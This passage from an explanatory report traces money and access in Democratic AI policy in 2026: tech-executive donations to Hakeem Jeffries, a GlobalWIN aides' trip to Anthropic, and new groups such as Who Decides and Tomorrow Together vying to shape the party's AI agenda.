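After the Sun's story, critics pointed to money Jeffries had raised from technology executives. Truthout reported $150,000 from executives at Anduril, which makes weapons and surveillance systems, and $44,300 from an executive at Palantir. The Anduril figure is slightly too high. *The Money Behind Hakeem Jeffries* (Shaw, 2026) puts it at $144,300, based on FEC filings. Chief executive Brian Schimpf gave $100,000 in April 2026, and chief operating officer Matthew Grimm gave $44,300 in August. The Palantir executive, Mehdi Allhassani, gave in February 2025.

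These gifts went to joint fundraising committees, which divide what they raise among several candidates and party groups. Jeffries's own campaign could legally receive at most $7,000 from each donor for the primary and general election combined, or $21,000 from all three donors. The rest still helped him, because leaders earn their colleagues' loyalty by raising money for them.

The donors' interests had little to do with the commission's dispute over safety tests and state laws. Anduril and Palantir sell to the government. In March, the Army announced a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, and in 2025 ICE paid Palantir $30 million to develop software for tracking immigrants. Democratic investigations of Trump's contracts could hurt those companies more than a testing requirement for AI developers would. Jeffries's office did not answer Shaw's questions about whether the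 gifts would affect legislation or oversight.

Shaw's October article on the fundraiser Helen Milby bears more directly on AI policy. Milby is the treasurer and top paid fundraising adviser of the New Democrats' PAC, which paid her firm $462,000 between January 2025 and August 2026. She also advises Chamber of Progress and runs GlobalWIN, a nonprofit whose corporate partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

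In September, GlobalWIN took congressional aides, including Jeffries's deputy chief of staff, Emily Noriega-May, to the San Francisco Bay Area. At Anthropic, they discussed AI policy with Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. GlobalWIN had also invited aides to Republican leaders, but the trip gave Anthropic time with a senior member of Jeffries's staff in the month he was deciding how to respond to Coxon's warning. The research on access suggests that donors get to see more senior officials. Anthropic didn't need a super PAC to get this meeting, and a corporate partnership with a nonprofit seems to have worked just as well.

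### Competing to write the party's 2028 agenda

Other groups were trying to shape Democratic AI policy before the next presidential election. After losing his primary, Alex Bores started one of them, a nonprofit called Who Decides, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. They launched it on 15 September, two days before Truthout republished Goldstein's article. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune's *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*.

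Bores wanted to unite the advocacy groups that Democrats already trusted around "a shared floor of an agenda", rather than give them a finished program. Who Decides planned to work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states. Bores said seven major Democratic presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, along with 16 Democratic members of Congress in the week after Coxon resigned.

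Tomorrow Together, the Democratic group that had run ads against House Republicans over state AI rules, announced a research project on 13 November. The project would start with $1.1 million and study how to talk to voters about AI and respond to their concerns, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), an Associated Press story. The group had spent $6.5 million in the midterms supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, thought there might be "more and worse AI incidents in the next year" and wanted Democrats to be ready.

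The Associated Press gave Tomorrow Together's budget but did not name its funders, and Who Decides, as a nonprofit, can generally keep its donors private. Who those donors are matters because many donors to Bores's congressional campaign worked in the AI industry. If the same people are funding Who Decides, part of the industry is helping to write the agenda of a group that wants to regulate it. If they aren't, Bores could easily answer the charge Lasher made against him in June by disclosing who is.

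Chamber of Progress names its corporate backers and says openly that it aims to "shape the kind of Democrats who win in 2026". Bores and Tomorrow Together may be closer to what most voters want, but the public knows less about who funds them.
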